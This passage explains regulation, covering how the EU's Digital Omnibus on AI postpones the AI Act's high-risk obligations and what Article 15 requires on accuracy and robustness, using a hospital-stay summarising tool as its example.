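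The duty does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include many medical devices. A tool that only summarises hospital stays might not count as high-risk, so its provider has to settle this first.

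Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but it does not set an invention rate at which a system passes or fails. A provider could still use corrupted-record tests as evidence of resilience. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article also provides for the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It covers deliberate manipulation separately, under cybersecurity, so a good result on accidental errors would not meet that part of the requirement.
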